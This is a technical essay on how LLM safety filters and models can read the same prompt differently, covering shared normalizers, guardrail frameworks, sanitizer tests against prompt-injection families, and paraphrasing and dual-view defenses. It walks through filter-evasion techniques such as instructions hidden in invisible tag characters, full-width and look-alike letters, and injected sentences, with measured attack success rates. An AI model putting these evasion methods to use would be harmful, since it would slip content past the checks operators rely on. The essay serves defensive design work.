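Suppose N turns both x and y into z. This was a problem when only the filter read z, because the model still received x or y. Now the model receives z too, so J(m(x)) = J(z) = J(m(y)), and a verdict that is right for one prompt is right for the other. A perfect filter is possible only if J agrees on all the prompts that the filter path merges, and a shared normalizer guarantees this agreement.

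Giving both components the same normalized text helps most when the normalizer deletes characters. If it deletes tag characters, the invisible question about polishing silver in the earlier example reaches neither the filter nor the model. The filter passes "What time do you open?", and the model answers only that question.

Lower-casing turns both the request for a guide from Poland and the request for a guide to polishing into "can you recommend a polish guide?" Neither component can tell the two requests apart, so the operator has to decide how to treat an ambiguous question. One of the two visitors may still get an unhelpful answer, which is a drawback of replacing the visitor's text that the fourth premise has to account for.

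Collisions can come back if the raw text influences the model in some other way. For example, the application might search the museum's website with the raw question, so that "Polish" finds pages about Polish artists and "polish" finds pages about silver care. The model could then tell from the pages which question the visitor had asked, so the filter would need to read them too.

### A precedent in network security

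Ptacek and Newsham had shown that a network monitor can't always predict how a computer will interpret the packets it receives. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed rewriting the packets so that the monitor wouldn't have to predict this. Their traffic normalizer processes all traffic entering a site and sends its output to both the monitor and the receiving computer.

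In their main example, a sender transmits each of four characters twice, with different content the second time. Depending on which copies the receiving computer keeps, it reads "root", "nice" or one of 14 other strings. A monitor could track every possible reading, but the number doubles with each ambiguous character. The normalizer instead overwrites each later copy with the original, so the monitor and the receiving computer both read "noct", which isn't a word. This ensures that there is only one text to judge, without determining what the sender meant.

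Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field and identified 73 such repairs, of which their program, norm, performed 54. They ran norm on its own output to confirm that a second pass changed nothing. On a PC that cost less than $1,000, norm processed about 100,000 packets a second in memory, which they judged fast enough for a two-way link of 100 megabits per second.

They were open about the costs:

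- Some repairs break legitimate uses. Raising a packet's "time to live", the number of hops it may still travel, ensures that it reaches its destination, but disables traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on packets expiring early.
- Some repairs slow connections down. The normalizer can remove an option whose value it might lose track of after a restart, but fast long-distance connections need that option to perform well.
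- The normalizer has to store unfinished messages, so an attacker can try to fill its memory. It can respond by dropping connections, and the attacker may then be able to make it drop legitimate ones.
- A normalizer on the incoming side doesn't clean traffic from inside the site before the monitor reads it.

Handley and colleagues left these choices to each site but thought people tend to undervalue preserving what a protocol lets its users do.

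Packets are easier to normalize than prompts in one respect. Protocol specifications define many packets as malformed, and the normalizer can repair or drop those with little or no harm to legitimate users. Prompts have no such specification, so an operator can't assume that an odd-looking string is a mistake.

A prompt normalizer can also crash. If the application then gives the raw text to the model but not the filter, the differential returns. The application should reject the request instead, so a crash can take the whole assistant offline.

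### When two components read one text differently

Giving both components the same string doesn't guarantee that they interpret it the same way. Their tokenizers may split it differently, and one component may recognize a word that the other doesn't. Even two versions of one model can differ. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested Laya, an open model that reads a text and chooses among named options, and their own fine-tuned copy of it. They gave both models byte-identical inputs with an added sentence saying that the answer was definitely not a particular wrong option. The released model then chose that option on 31.9% of the items it had previously answered correctly, and the fine-tuned copy did so on 3.4%.

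Traffic normalizers have a similar limit. Handley and colleagues describe a sender that transmits "robot" with the "b" marked as urgent. The receiving program reads either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings, and a normalizer can't rewrite the packet to match the correct reading without knowing those settings. They didn't expect this to matter much, because a program keeps the same setting for a whole connection and the monitor can follow both readings. A language model has no equivalent setting that a filter could look up.

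This objection limits the conclusion but doesn't refute the argument. The first premise is only that a verdict on the wrong text is poor evidence, which allows for a classifier that sometimes misjudges the right text. A shared normalizer removes one cause of error, and training can help reduce the classifier's remaining errors.

However, the word "only" in the premise is too strong. A verdict on "what time do you open?" is good evidence about "What time do you open?", because capital letters don't change what the visitor is asking. So a verdict can carry over to a different text if the same verdict is right for both. But an attacker chooses the prompt, and will look for one where the two texts need different verdicts. If both components receive identical strings, the operator doesn't have to assume that the verdict carries over.

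The filter also has to read all of the shared text. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, has a guardrail component that accepts up to 12,000 characters for combined model evaluation. Longer input produces an error, so the component never silently checks just the beginning.

### How frameworks return changed text

Developers don't have to build the shared normalizer from scratch, because several guardrail frameworks can rewrite prompts as well as screen them. NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Guardrails processes messages in steps called rails. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* page, an input rail can reject a user's message or alter it, for instance by rephrasing it or masking sensitive data.

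If the developer runs only the input rails and calls the model separately, the application has to handle the altered message itself. NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference* lists three possible results: the original string if the rails allowed it unchanged, the altered string if a rail rewrote it, or a standard refusal. All three arrive in the same field, so an application that forwards the field without checking it could send the model "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" as though the visitor had typed it. This approach also requires the library's LLMRails engine. The alternative engine, IORails, calls the main model and returns a generated answer, which an unmodified application would treat as the visitor's cleaned-up question.

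NVIDIA recommends a different method, check(), for checking messages without generating an answer. It returns a status (passed, modified or blocked) and the final content after the rails have run. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* describes a web endpoint that returns a status of success or blocked, and suggests using it to screen messages before forwarding them. An application that receives only a status can forward only its own copy of the message, even if a rail checked a rewritten version.

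LLM Guard, a library from the security company Protect AI, consists of separate scanners. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* page shows that a scanner returns the sanitized prompt, whether the prompt is valid, and a risk score. Shuciran's tutorial *Sanitizing Prompts with LLM Guard* shows that a developer can also pass a list of scanners to a single function, which returns the sanitized prompt and each scanner's result and score.

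An application that ignores the text its scanners return recreates the differential. Suppose the museum's developer runs a scanner that deletes invisible characters, followed by one that looks for forbidden subjects. The visitor's question about opening hours again contains a hidden question about polishing. The scanners return "What time do you open?" and report that it is valid. If the next line of code sends the model the variable "prompt" instead of "sanitized_prompt", the model receives both questions.

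This mistake produces no error message, and tests with plain English won't reveal it because both variables hold the same string. A developer can make it less likely by assigning the normalized text to the original variable, which overwrites the raw text. A good test is to send a harmless question in full-width letters through a normalizer that converts them, and log what the model receives.

The mistake is worse if the application treats cleaned text as having passed. Flowable, which makes software for automating business processes, documents an integration with LLM Guard that does this. If a text fails validation but LLM Guard has sanitized it, for example by removing personal data, the script sets "passed" to true and stores the rewritten text in another field. This is safe as long as the next step uses that field, but a step that checked only "passed" would forward the original text,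 which had failed.

Other products avoid this problem by rejecting content that the filter alters or by forwarding the altered version. The *Prompt Security* page for LiteLLM, a gateway server that relays requests from applications to models, describes a file scanner that returns a verdict of "allow", "modify" or "block". By default, the gateway rejects a request when the verdict is "modify". The operator can have it send the sanitized file instead, but neither setting sends the original to the model.

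Even when the application uses the returned text, some checks may have run on an earlier version. The example in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists two checks followed by a step that masks sensitive data. If they run in that order, the checks run on the unmasked message and the model receives the masked one. Masking a phone number is unlikely to make a permitted question forbidden. But a developer who put NFKC normalization after the checks would be validating before canonicalizing, a mistake MITRE lists as CWE-180.

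Running the steps in parallel also causes problems. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that rails which change the input can give wrong results in parallel, because the outcome depends on which finishes first, and tells developers to run them in sequence. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an experimental mode in which the model starts answering while the input rails are still running. The page covers rails that find a message safe or unsafe, but not rails that alter it. An altered message would arrive too late, because the model would already be working from the original. An operator who wants the extra speed can run the normalizer first and then start the filter and the model together, since Unicode normalization takes very little time compared with either.

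### Text that never passed the boundary

The third premise is that nothing after the boundary changes the text. This is false in most deployments if "the text" means everything the model reads, of which the visitor's latest message may be only a small part.

| Source of text | How it can avoid the normalizer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The application adds it after the boundary | Normalize the template once, before deployment |
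| Conversation history | The application stored each message as it arrived | Store the normalized message |
| Retrieved documents | They come from a search index | Normalize each document before the filter and model read it |
| Tool output | It arrives while the agent is working | Normalize each result before the filter and model read it |

A traffic normalizer that restarts has no record of the connections already open, a problem Handley and colleagues call a cold start. Similarly, when an operator installs a prompt normalizer, the histories of conversations already in progress contain raw messages. The application has to normalize those messages once or restart the conversations.

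Frameworks often treat these sources separately, so an operator who configures one hasn't necessarily covered the others. NeMo Guardrails has input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for document excerpts and execution rails for an agent's actions. Its check() method doesn't run the rails for tool calls or tool results. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how a gateway that handles an agent's tool calls can apply the same rails to them as to other sources.

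Putting the boundary around the model's context instead of around the application best answers the objection. Every piece of text then goes through N when it enters the context, whatever its source. If N is idempotent, a developer who isn't sure whether a document is already normalized can normalize it anyway. When pieces of text are joined, the join still needs to be checked.

The premise can also allow later steps, provided that they don't change normalized text. Each later step g must satisfy g(N(x)) = N(x), as NFC does when N is NFKC.

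### What counts as an acceptable substitute

A good answer to N(x) must also be a good answer to x, for every permitted question x that users are likely to ask. Forbidden questions don't matter, since the application refuses them. Whether the condition holds depends on the normalizer, the users and the task. NFKC would satisfy it for nearly all English questions about opening hours, but not for the question from the visitor who asked about Room 1² and got an answer about Room 12.

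### Tests of sanitizers in front of a model

Khan and P's experiment gives some idea of what a normalizer achieves when the model reads the normalized text. They call their normalizers sanitizers because they delete suspicious sentences as well as change characters. The experiment had no separate filter, so it measured how often attacks changed Laya's answers rather than how often a filter missed an attack. Still, Laya resembles a filter, which chooses between "pass" and "block".

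The test set contained 566 items written by a language model. Khan and P applied 81 edits to each item and grouped most of them into 13 attack families. They allowed themselves to consult only four families when writing the first sanitizer, and recorded a fingerprint of its code before producing any results for the other nine. This frozen sanitizer removes one kind of invisible character, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes in Latin words, collapses certain repetitions and deletes sentences that match a list of phrases.

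Khan and P wrote a second, broader sanitizer before they had any results, but with all the families in mind. It applies NFKC, deletes all format and control characters, and uses a longer list of phrases. They call it "informed" and don't count its results as a test on unseen attacks.

The table gives the attack success rate against the fine-tuned model, as a percentage of the items it answered correctly before the attack.

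| Attack families | Known to the frozen sanitizer? | No sanitizer | Frozen | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions and leaked answers | Yes | 22.9 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Character noise and neutral filler | Yes | 17.5 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| New kinds of injected sentence | No | 36.8 | 27.0 | 15.5 |
| Edited option descriptions and decoy options | No | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Other Unicode changes | No | 34.9 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
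| Disguised injections | No | 15.5 | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| Floods of extra text | No | 21.6 | 21.4 | 26.6 |

The frozen sanitizer cut the success of the known injections by 72%, but it cut the success of the new injected sentences by only 27%. The released model showed a similar gap, with cuts of 82% and 26%. Developers who test a sanitizer on the attacks they designed it to stop will therefore overestimate how well it works.

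The gap isn't visible for changes to characters. The frozen sanitizer cut success by about 31% for known noise and filler and by 32% for unseen Unicode changes, though the comparison is rough because the known group includes typing errors and filler that the sanitizer has no rule for. The informed sanitizer did far better on the Unicode changes, cutting success from 34.9% to 1.5%, partly because it was written with those changes in mind. Another reason is probably that Unicode assigns every character to a category, whereas no standard lists all the ways to phrase an instruction. A single rule can therefore delete all format characters, including some that the developer has never heard of.

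Both sanitizers are less effective against attackers who can try many variations. Khan and P estimated this effect by counting an attack as successful if any of 34 unseen strings worked on an item. Success against the frozen sanitizer rose from about 18% for the average string to 84.2%, close to the 87.0% without any sanitizer. Success against the informed sanitizer reached 54.0%.

Neither sanitizer measurably reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy on unaltered items. But those items were synthetic, and accuracy at choosing an option is weak evidence that a model that writes answers would still answer well. Khan and P make no claim about such models. They tested only versions of one encoder, and used only a few handwritten strings in most families.

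They also trained the model on examples from the four known families. Without a sanitizer, 4.1% of the new injected sentences succeeded against the trained model, compared with 36.8% against the earlier fine-tuned model. The success rate for character changes and filler fell much less, from 23.0% to 16.0%. Adding the informed sanitizer lowered the rates to 2.4% for injected sentences and 9.1% for character changes and filler. This suggests using a shared normalizer to handle the characters and the trained filter and model to handle the sentences. Rules that delete whole sentences are also the most likely to remove something a visitor meant to ask.

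## What the model loses when it receives normalized text

A shared normalizer replaces the user's text with a normalized version before the model receives it. The effect on the model can be isolated by comparing two deployments in which the filter reads N(x), the normalized form of prompt x. The model receives x in the first deployment and N(x) in the second. The filter blocks the same prompts in both, so the loss is the difference in how well the model answers the prompts that pass.

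When normalization distorts the text the model receives, the visitor may get a fluent answer to a different question, with no sign that anything went wrong. The same error in the filter's input can change only whether the question is blocked, and a visitor whose harmless question is blocked sees the refusal and can rephrase.

### What each step can remove

Suppose a museum visitor asks, "What is 2⁵?" The answer is 32, but NFKC turns the superscript into an ordinary digit, so the model receives "What is 25?" and may reply that it is a perfect square. Mixed fractions can also change value because NFKC expands "½" into a 1, a slash and a 2, so "1½ cups of plaster" becomes "11⁄2 cups", or five and a half. Many such changes don't alter the meaning, as when H₂O becomes H2O.

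Deleting invisible characters can change words. The Persian for "a letter" (nāme-i) contains a zero-width non-joiner, and deleting it leaves the spelling of "names of" (nāmhā-ye). In Malayalam, a language of southern India, older texts use a zero-width joiner to write the last consonant of "avan" (he), and deleting it leaves "avanu" (to him). Unicode gave these consonants their own characters in 2008, so newer text often avoids the problem.

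Emoji depend on invisible characters too. The woman astronaut emoji is made of a woman, a joiner and a rocket, and without the joiner the model receives a woman and a rocket as separate emoji. If the normalizer deletes tag characters, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales all become the same black flag, and the model can't tell which one the user sent.

Look-alike folding garbles "Москва", as described earlier, and it can also damage formulas. Physicists write the pressure under a column of water as p = ρgh, where the Greek letter ρ is the water's density. A table that replaces ρ with the Latin p turns this into p = pgh. A model may still recognize this well-known formula, but it would have more trouble with one a student had just derived.

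Whitespace matters in program code. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop:

```
for guest in guests:
    greet(guest)
lock_door()
```

In a Python program that loops over guests and locks a door, indentation shows whether the door locks after every guest or once at the end. If a normalizer puts the program on one line, it no longer runs, and a model asked to repair it can't tell which was intended. Tables copied from a spreadsheet also depend on whitespace, because two tabs in a row mark an empty cell. Collapsing them into one moves the rest of the row into the wrong columns.

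In some questions, the deleted characters are the subject. Suppose the museum's web developer pastes in a ticket code that the booking system keeps rejecting, and asks whether it contains hidden characters. If the normalizer has deleted them, the model finds none and reports that the code is clean. (Stripping control strings does the same to a developer who asks about one.)

### From mild to severe

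For an assistant with users in many countries, the steps rank roughly like this, from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Before | After | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | "é" as two code points | "é" as one code point | Almost nobody |
| Lower-casing | Does the US lend paintings? | does the us lend paintings? | People asking about names and abbreviations |
| NFKC | 2⁵ | 25 | People writing mathematics |
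| Deleting invisible characters | "a letter" in Persian | "names of" in Persian | Users of Persian, some Indic scripts and emoji |
| Collapsing whitespace | Three lines of Python | One line | Programmers |
| Look-alike folding | Москва | mocĸвa | Anyone writing in Cyrillic or Greek |
| Translation into English | ¿Dónde están las gafas? | Where are the glasses? | Everyone writing in another language |

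The order in the middle depends on the users. Collapsing whitespace hardly affects questions about opening hours, but it would ruin a coding assistant.

NFC ranks first because it only merges sequences that represent the same character. It may also help a little. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) includes three pairs of 1.27-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether their tokenizers apply NFC. The models with NFC predicted text slightly better in all three pairs, and in two the gap was larger than run-to-run variation. These models also had NFC during training, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when an operator adds NFC in front of a model that has already been trained.

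TokSuite, a benchmark by Altıntaş and colleagues, provides evidence on several other steps because it alters questions in some of the ways a normalizer would. Its results are given as relative drops, the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses when the question is altered. Lower-casing English questions caused an average drop of 7% across the fourteen models, and removing the spaces caused a drop of 17%. The drop was 16% for Turkish questions typed on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s" much as accent removal does. Writing Persian and Chinese in Latin letters caused drops of 55% and 60%.

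The last result supports translit's advice not to convert a prompt's script before sending it to a multilingual model. The library's documentation also gives the reason that modern tokenizers already apply NFC or NFKC, but this reason is weaker because most of the fourteen tokenizers in TokSuite apply neither.

How much the model loses also depends on the text it was trained on. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose tokenizer applied NFKC and case folding throughout training. When the developers converted the model to another format, the tokenizer lost its normalizer. The model then scored only 25.0 on a Portuguese version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was close to a million. The developers warn that the fault didn't show in average perplexity over long passages. Restoring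 NFKC and lower-casing reproduced the training tokenization on all five of their test strings.

If a model's tokenizer already applies NFKC, raw text is unfamiliar to the model. Applying NFKC before the filter loses no further information, because the model would have received the normalized text anyway.

Normalization designed for particular scripts can also make a tokenizer more efficient. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) trained tokenizers for 17 languages with and without it. In one comparison, normalization reduced the average number of tokens per word from 1.695 to 1.663, or about 2%. This reduction saves a little computation, but it doesn't show whether a model answers better.

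### What NFKC does for a model

TokSuite's main set has 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, which native speakers translated and altered. With added mathematics and science questions, the benchmark has about 5,000 examples.

Of the fourteen models' tokenizers, only XGLM's applies NFKC. The table compares the relative drop for the model that uses it with the average for all fourteen models.

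| Alteration | XGLM's tokenizer (NFKC) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width, superscript and other styles that NFKC converts | 9% | 59% |
| Upside-down, spaced-out and other styles that NFKC doesn't undo | 53% | 45% |
| Optional accents and tone marks, non-English | 49% | 44% |
| Typing and scanning errors, non-English | 22% | 21% |

NFKC helps a great deal with the styles it converts and apparently with little else. The two models that apply NFC, with tokenizers from Qwen 3 and Aya, each lost 63% on the first group, about as much as models with no normalization, because NFC does not convert these styles.

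Tokenizers differ in many ways, as Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge. XGLM's also has one of the largest vocabularies, splits words with a different algorithm from most of the others, collapses whitespace, and replaces or removes zero-width characters. Any of these could affect its scores, but they are unlikely to explain its large lead on the first group of styles, because the same tokenizer did worst of the fourteen on the second group. mBERT's tokenizer treats whitespace and zero-width characters similarly but doesn't apply NFKC, and the model using it lost 67% on the first group.

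The other results are much harder to attribute to normalization. TokenMonster's tokenizer, which applies NFD, had the smallest average drop across the benchmark, at 17%. Altıntaş and colleagues, who don't credit NFD for this, suggest that the tokenizer did well because it splits each word more consistently, whether or not the word follows a space or begins with a capital.

The results for zero-width characters are also mixed. Adding them to Persian questions lowered the models' scores by 24% on average. The drop was smaller for mBERT (9%) and XGLM (19%), the two models whose tokenizers replace or remove the characters. But it was only 17% and 18% for the models with BLOOM's and TokenMonster's tokenizers, which keep them. The test added characters where they didn't belong, so it doesn't measure the harm of deleting a non-joiner that a Persian word needs.

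TokSuite mostly measures what a model gains from normalization. The capital of France is Paris whether the question is in ordinary or full-width letters, so discarding the style can't change the right answer. But normalization can turn "What is 2⁵?" into "What is 25?", which has a different answer. This kind of loss may partly explain why XGLM had the largest drop of any model on mathematics and science questions with Unicode formatting, at 27% against an average of 19%. However, that part of the benchmark is small, and XGLM's treatment of whitespace may also have contributed.

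Building NFKC into the tokenizer also limits what a model can write. Altıntaş and colleagues note that XGLM's tokenizer can't faithfully generate many styled characters. A separate normalizer in front of the model changes only the input, so the model can still write "2⁵" in an answer.

More capable models may gain less from NFKC. Increasing a model's size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, with the same tokenizer, didn't reduce its drop on Unicode formatting, which stayed between 57% and 60%. Models from other developers, many of them trained for much longer, lost 46% on average, and Qwen3-8B-Base lost 30%. The models behind leading assistants in 2026 are much stronger than any of these and may read styled letters well without normalization. NFKC would still turn 2⁵ into 25, so it could harm them as much as it harms weaker models.

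### Paraphrasing the prompt

Some defenses have another language model rewrite the whole prompt. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report an early test in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They wanted to remove strings that an optimization program had added to harmful requests, reasoning that a paraphrase would keep the request but lose the string. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and three open models answered them.

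Paraphrasing cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no added string. For Guanaco the rate fell from 96% to 33%, also close to the rate without an added string. Paraphrasing achieved little for Alpaca, which complied with most harmful requests anyway.

To measure the loss, Jain and colleagues paraphrased the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares the quality of models' answers. Performance fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The paraphrases also had a limit of 100 tokens, which probably removed details from longer instructions.

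Jain and colleagues also tried a defense that leaves the string unchanged but splits it into smaller tokens than usual. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.41 to 47.64 and Guanaco's from 53.23 to 48.94, relative losses of 12% and 8%. A model can therefore respond less well to unchanged text if the text is split into unfamiliar tokens.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a newer test that found no loss of quality from paraphrasing. Harmless prompts scored an average of 0.287 for quality without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. The score isn't comparable with AlpacaEval's, and the models and tasks were different, so the two results don't show how much of the improvement came from better paraphrasers. According to the paper, paraphrasing would probably still do more damage when the prompt is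 complicated or a weaker model does the rewriting.

Average answer quality can also hide rare but serious errors. If a paraphraser changes a digit of the booking reference in one email out of a hundred, the average may hardly change, but one visitor in a hundred could get someone else's booking.

### Estimating the damage

An operator can estimate how many answers normalization makes worse by multiplying the number of prompts by the share that the normalizer alters, and then by the share of altered prompts that get a worse answer as a result. In a hypothetical case where an assistant receives 1,000,000 prompts, the normalizer alters 3% of them, and a fifth of those get a worse answer as a result, the estimate is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 6,000 answers.

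Software can easily measure the first share by counting the prompts for which N(x) differs from x. To estimate the second, the operator can draw a random sample of altered prompts that passed the filter, have the model answer both versions, and ask reviewers to compare the answers without telling them which is which. If 100 out of 500 pairs show damage, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the total is probably between 5,000 and 7,000. The reviewers should also count answers that normalization improved, since TokSuite suggests there may be many.

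The total does not show which users are affected. Suppose that 20,000 of the million prompts are in Russian, and that look-alike folding alters all of them and spoils the answers to half. Those 10,000 damaged answers are only 1% of the total, which might look acceptable, but they are half of the answers to Russian prompts. An operator should therefore calculate the rate separately for each language and for tasks such as coding.

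### Delay and audit records

Unicode normalization adds almost no delay. Translation and paraphrasing can add a noticeable delay because another model has to write out the new text. The filter and the target model can still run in parallel if only the filter needs that text, but if the target model needs it too, it can't start until the rewriting is finished, as the Gemini study points out for retrieved emails. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, rewriting a 300-token email takes three seconds.

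Normalization also complicates record-keeping. If the application stores only the normalized text, nobody can later check whether a visitor typed 2⁵ or 25, or whether an email contained hidden instructions. If it stores only the raw text, an investigator can't see what text the model received. For a step with fixed rules, such as NFKC, the application can store just the raw text and the exact version of the normalizer, since running it again gives the same result. A paraphraser may produce something different each time, so the application has to save its output too.

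The raw records need some protection because they may contain personal data that a later step masked, and they still contain any hidden instructions. If an assistant later reads the log to summarize complaints, it receives the unnormalized text.

### Limiting the loss

Several measures can reduce the damage, but some of them reopen the preprocessing differential.

| Measure | Filter receives | Model receives | Differential? |
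|---|---|---|---|
| Use only NFC | NFC text | NFC text | No |
| Use NFC for the model and stronger steps for the filter | Folded text | NFC text | Yes |
| Write 2⁵ as 2^5 before applying NFKC | Text with 2^5 | Text with 2^5 | No |
| Replace hidden characters with visible labels | Labelled text | Labelled text | No |
| Exempt exact-copy tasks for both components | Raw text | Raw text | No |
| Exempt exact-copy tasks for the model only | Normalized text | Raw text | Yes |
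| Paraphrase only suspicious prompts, after the filter | Original text | Paraphrase | Yes |

Using only NFC is the simplest choice, but the filter then has to recognize full-width and look-alike letters itself. Giving the model less heavily normalized text than the filter gets avoids this, but collisions can then cause the filter to make errors again.

Converting a character to a plain equivalent preserves its meaning for both the filter and the model. Visible labels also preserve meaning: the developer with the faulty ticket code would see "[zero-width space]" in the middle of it. Labels would clutter ordinary Persian text, though, so a normalizer should leave joiners alone where the script needs them, leave joiners and tag characters alone in valid emoji, and label the rest.

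An exemption from normalization suits tasks in which every character matters, such as editing code or quoting a document. The operator should tie the exemption to a feature, such as a code editor, rather than to the wording of a request, because otherwise anyone could switch off the normalizer by asking for an exact copy. The filter also needs training on the raw text these tasks involve, including text with hidden characters.

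Jain and colleagues recommend combining paraphrasing with a detector, so that most prompts reach the model unchanged. One of their detectors, which looks for improbable stretches of text, flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. If paraphrasing lowers quality by 10% and only flagged prompts are paraphrased, the average loss across harmless prompts falls to about 0.9%, assuming that paraphrasing affects flagged prompts no more than others. To close the differential, the application has to run the filter on the paraphrase before the model reads it.

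## Checking the raw text as well, or instead

An operator can avoid damaging the model's input by sending the model the raw text and changing the filter instead. The filter can check two versions of each prompt, or the application can treat a large difference between the versions as a warning. The operator can also choose a filter that processes text much as the model does, or repair the model path without rewriting what the user typed.

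### Blocking a prompt if either version fails

A dual-view check runs the filter on both the raw text x and the normalized text N(x). In the simplest design, the application blocks the prompt if the filter flags either version and otherwise sends x to the model. The museum's filter would miss "ｐｏｌｉｓｈ" in the raw text but find it in the normalized text. Because the model receives x, a visitor's question about 2⁵ reaches it unchanged.

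The second check can add false blocks. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts in each version. The combined rate is 1% if it blocks the same prompts both times and 2% if it never blocks the same prompt twice. If the errors are independent, the filter blocks 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless prompts in both versions, so the combined rate is 1% + 1% − 0.01% = 1.99%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because most prompts are identical in both versions. If the normalizer changes 3% of harmless prompts, the verdicts can differ only for that 3%. Even if the errors on those prompts are independent, the combined error rate is 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 1.99%, or about 1.03%. The application can also skip the second run when the two strings match, so the filter runs about 3% more often rather than twice as often.

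The average rate can be much lower than the rate for some users. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 20% of the altered prompts in their raw form because its training data contained few full-width letters or Persian joiners. The overall rate rises only to about 1.6%, but the people who send those prompts have about 21% of them wrongly blocked.

An operator can offset the extra false blocks by making each check more lenient. If the two checks' errors are independent, each would need a false-block rate of about 0.5% to keep the total at 1%, and the filter would then catch fewer forbidden prompts in each version. Blocking a prompt only when both versions fail the check would also reduce false blocks, but it would let the full-width question through again.

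### Which collisions the second check resolves

A dual-view filter also receives the raw text x, so it has the information to distinguish an allowed prompt from a forbidden one with the same normalized text. Under the either-version rule, it judges both prompts correctly only if it passes the shared normalized text and the allowed raw text, and blocks the forbidden raw text.

The table applies this to four of the museum's collisions, with a filter that understands only English.

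| Step | Allowed and forbidden questions | Normalized copy | Raw copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent removal | About "pâte" (clay) and "pâté" (food) | Passes "pate" | Blocks only "pâté" | Both correct |
| Lower-casing | About a "Polish guide" and a "polish guide" | Blocks "polish guide" | Blocks only "polish guide" | False block for "Polish guide" |
| Translation | About "gafas" (spectacles) and "vasos" (drinking glasses) | Passes "glasses" | Passes both | Miss for "vasos" |
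| Deleting tag characters | About opening hours, without and with a hidden question about polishing | Passes | Passes both | Miss for the hidden question |

The second check can't help the visitor who wants a Polish guide, because a rule that blocks the text if either version is flagged can only add blocks. A classifier that reads both copies together could learn that the capital P matters. The normalized copy adds no information, since x already determines N(x), but including it means the classifier doesn't have to learn the conversion.

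In the last two rows, the filter can't read the raw form. A filter whose tokenizer turns every tag character into the same "unknown" token could detect their presence, but it couldn't distinguish a hidden question from the emoji for the flag of England. This is a serious weakness of dual-view checks, since operators often normalize text because the filter reads the raw form badly.

The model may also receive text that matches neither version. Suppose the operator checks the raw text and its NFKC form, and a later step deletes the noncharacter X from "deXlete". Both checks pass "deXlete", and the model receives "delete". The operator therefore has to include m(x) as one of the two versions. Adding more versions at random is a poor substitute, because five independent checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts would together block 4.9% of them and might still leave out m(x).

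Network engineers tried a similar approach called "bifurcating analysis", in which a monitor follows several possible readings of the same traffic. A contributor to the IDS mailing list, a forum on intrusion detection, called it fundamentally limited. The number of readings grows too fast, as in Handley and colleagues' example of repeated characters. An operator who runs the model path can compute m(x) instead of guessing.

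### Treating the difference as a warning

The application can also measure how much the normalizer changed. The normalizer changes nothing in an ordinary question about opening hours. If the same question also contains "How do I polish silver?" written in tag characters, the normalizer deletes 23 of the prompt's 45 characters. The application could then send the prompt to a slower filter, ask the visitor to retype it, or reject it.

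The number of changed characters is a crude measure. Turning "Room 1²" into "Room 12" changes one character and alters the meaning, while translation changes nearly every character of every Spanish prompt. It's better to look at what kind of character changed and where. For example, the emoji for the flag of England contains six tag characters in a fixed sequence, so an application can exempt valid flags, as Microsoft's researchers did in their email search, and reject any other tag characters.

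Another measure is the difference between the filter's scores for the raw and normalized text. If the raw text scores 0.05 and the normalized text 0.95, the normalizer changed something that affects the score. This measure ignores harmless changes such as a recombined accent, but it also misses hidden text that the filter can't read and the normalizer deletes, because both scores are low.

Most warnings will be false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 prompts contain hidden instructions, and a rule flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless prompts, or about 10,000. Fewer than 1% of its warnings are then correct. Rejecting every flagged prompt would be hard to justify unless the rule covers something with almost no legitimate use, such as tag characters outside flag emoji. A warning also gives less information than a verdict. Handley and colleagues point out that a monitor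 that detects an attempt at evasion may not be able to identify the attack behind it.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes several checks of this kind. The paper, by an independent researcher, catalogues 41 ways in which one part of a language-model system can wrongly trust another's output. Under one proposal, an application that retrieves stored text compares the current context with the one in which it saved the text. If the two differ greatly, the application handles the text more strictly or sends it for human review.

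Another option is to run a prompt again without the suspect passages and measure how much the answer changes. Suppose the museum does this with a question that contains invisible characters. If the model explains how to polish silver only when the characters are present, they carried meaning for the model. This test gives direct evidence of how the model reads the text, which the filter's scores can't provide, but generating a second answer for every prompt takes too much computation. The application would also have to hold back the first answer until the comparison was finished.

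Schwarz also recommends treating decoded text as new, untrusted input and checking it again before the model acts on it. Text extracted from an image should keep a label showing its origin and be checked at least as strictly as typed text. These measures are consistent with the rule of filtering after each rewriting step.

There is little evidence that the proposals work. In tests in August and September 2025, Schwarz found that several models often recovered instructions from disguised text. The tests did not cover the remedies, and Schwarz acknowledges that his own proposed defense, Countermind, still needs empirical evaluation.

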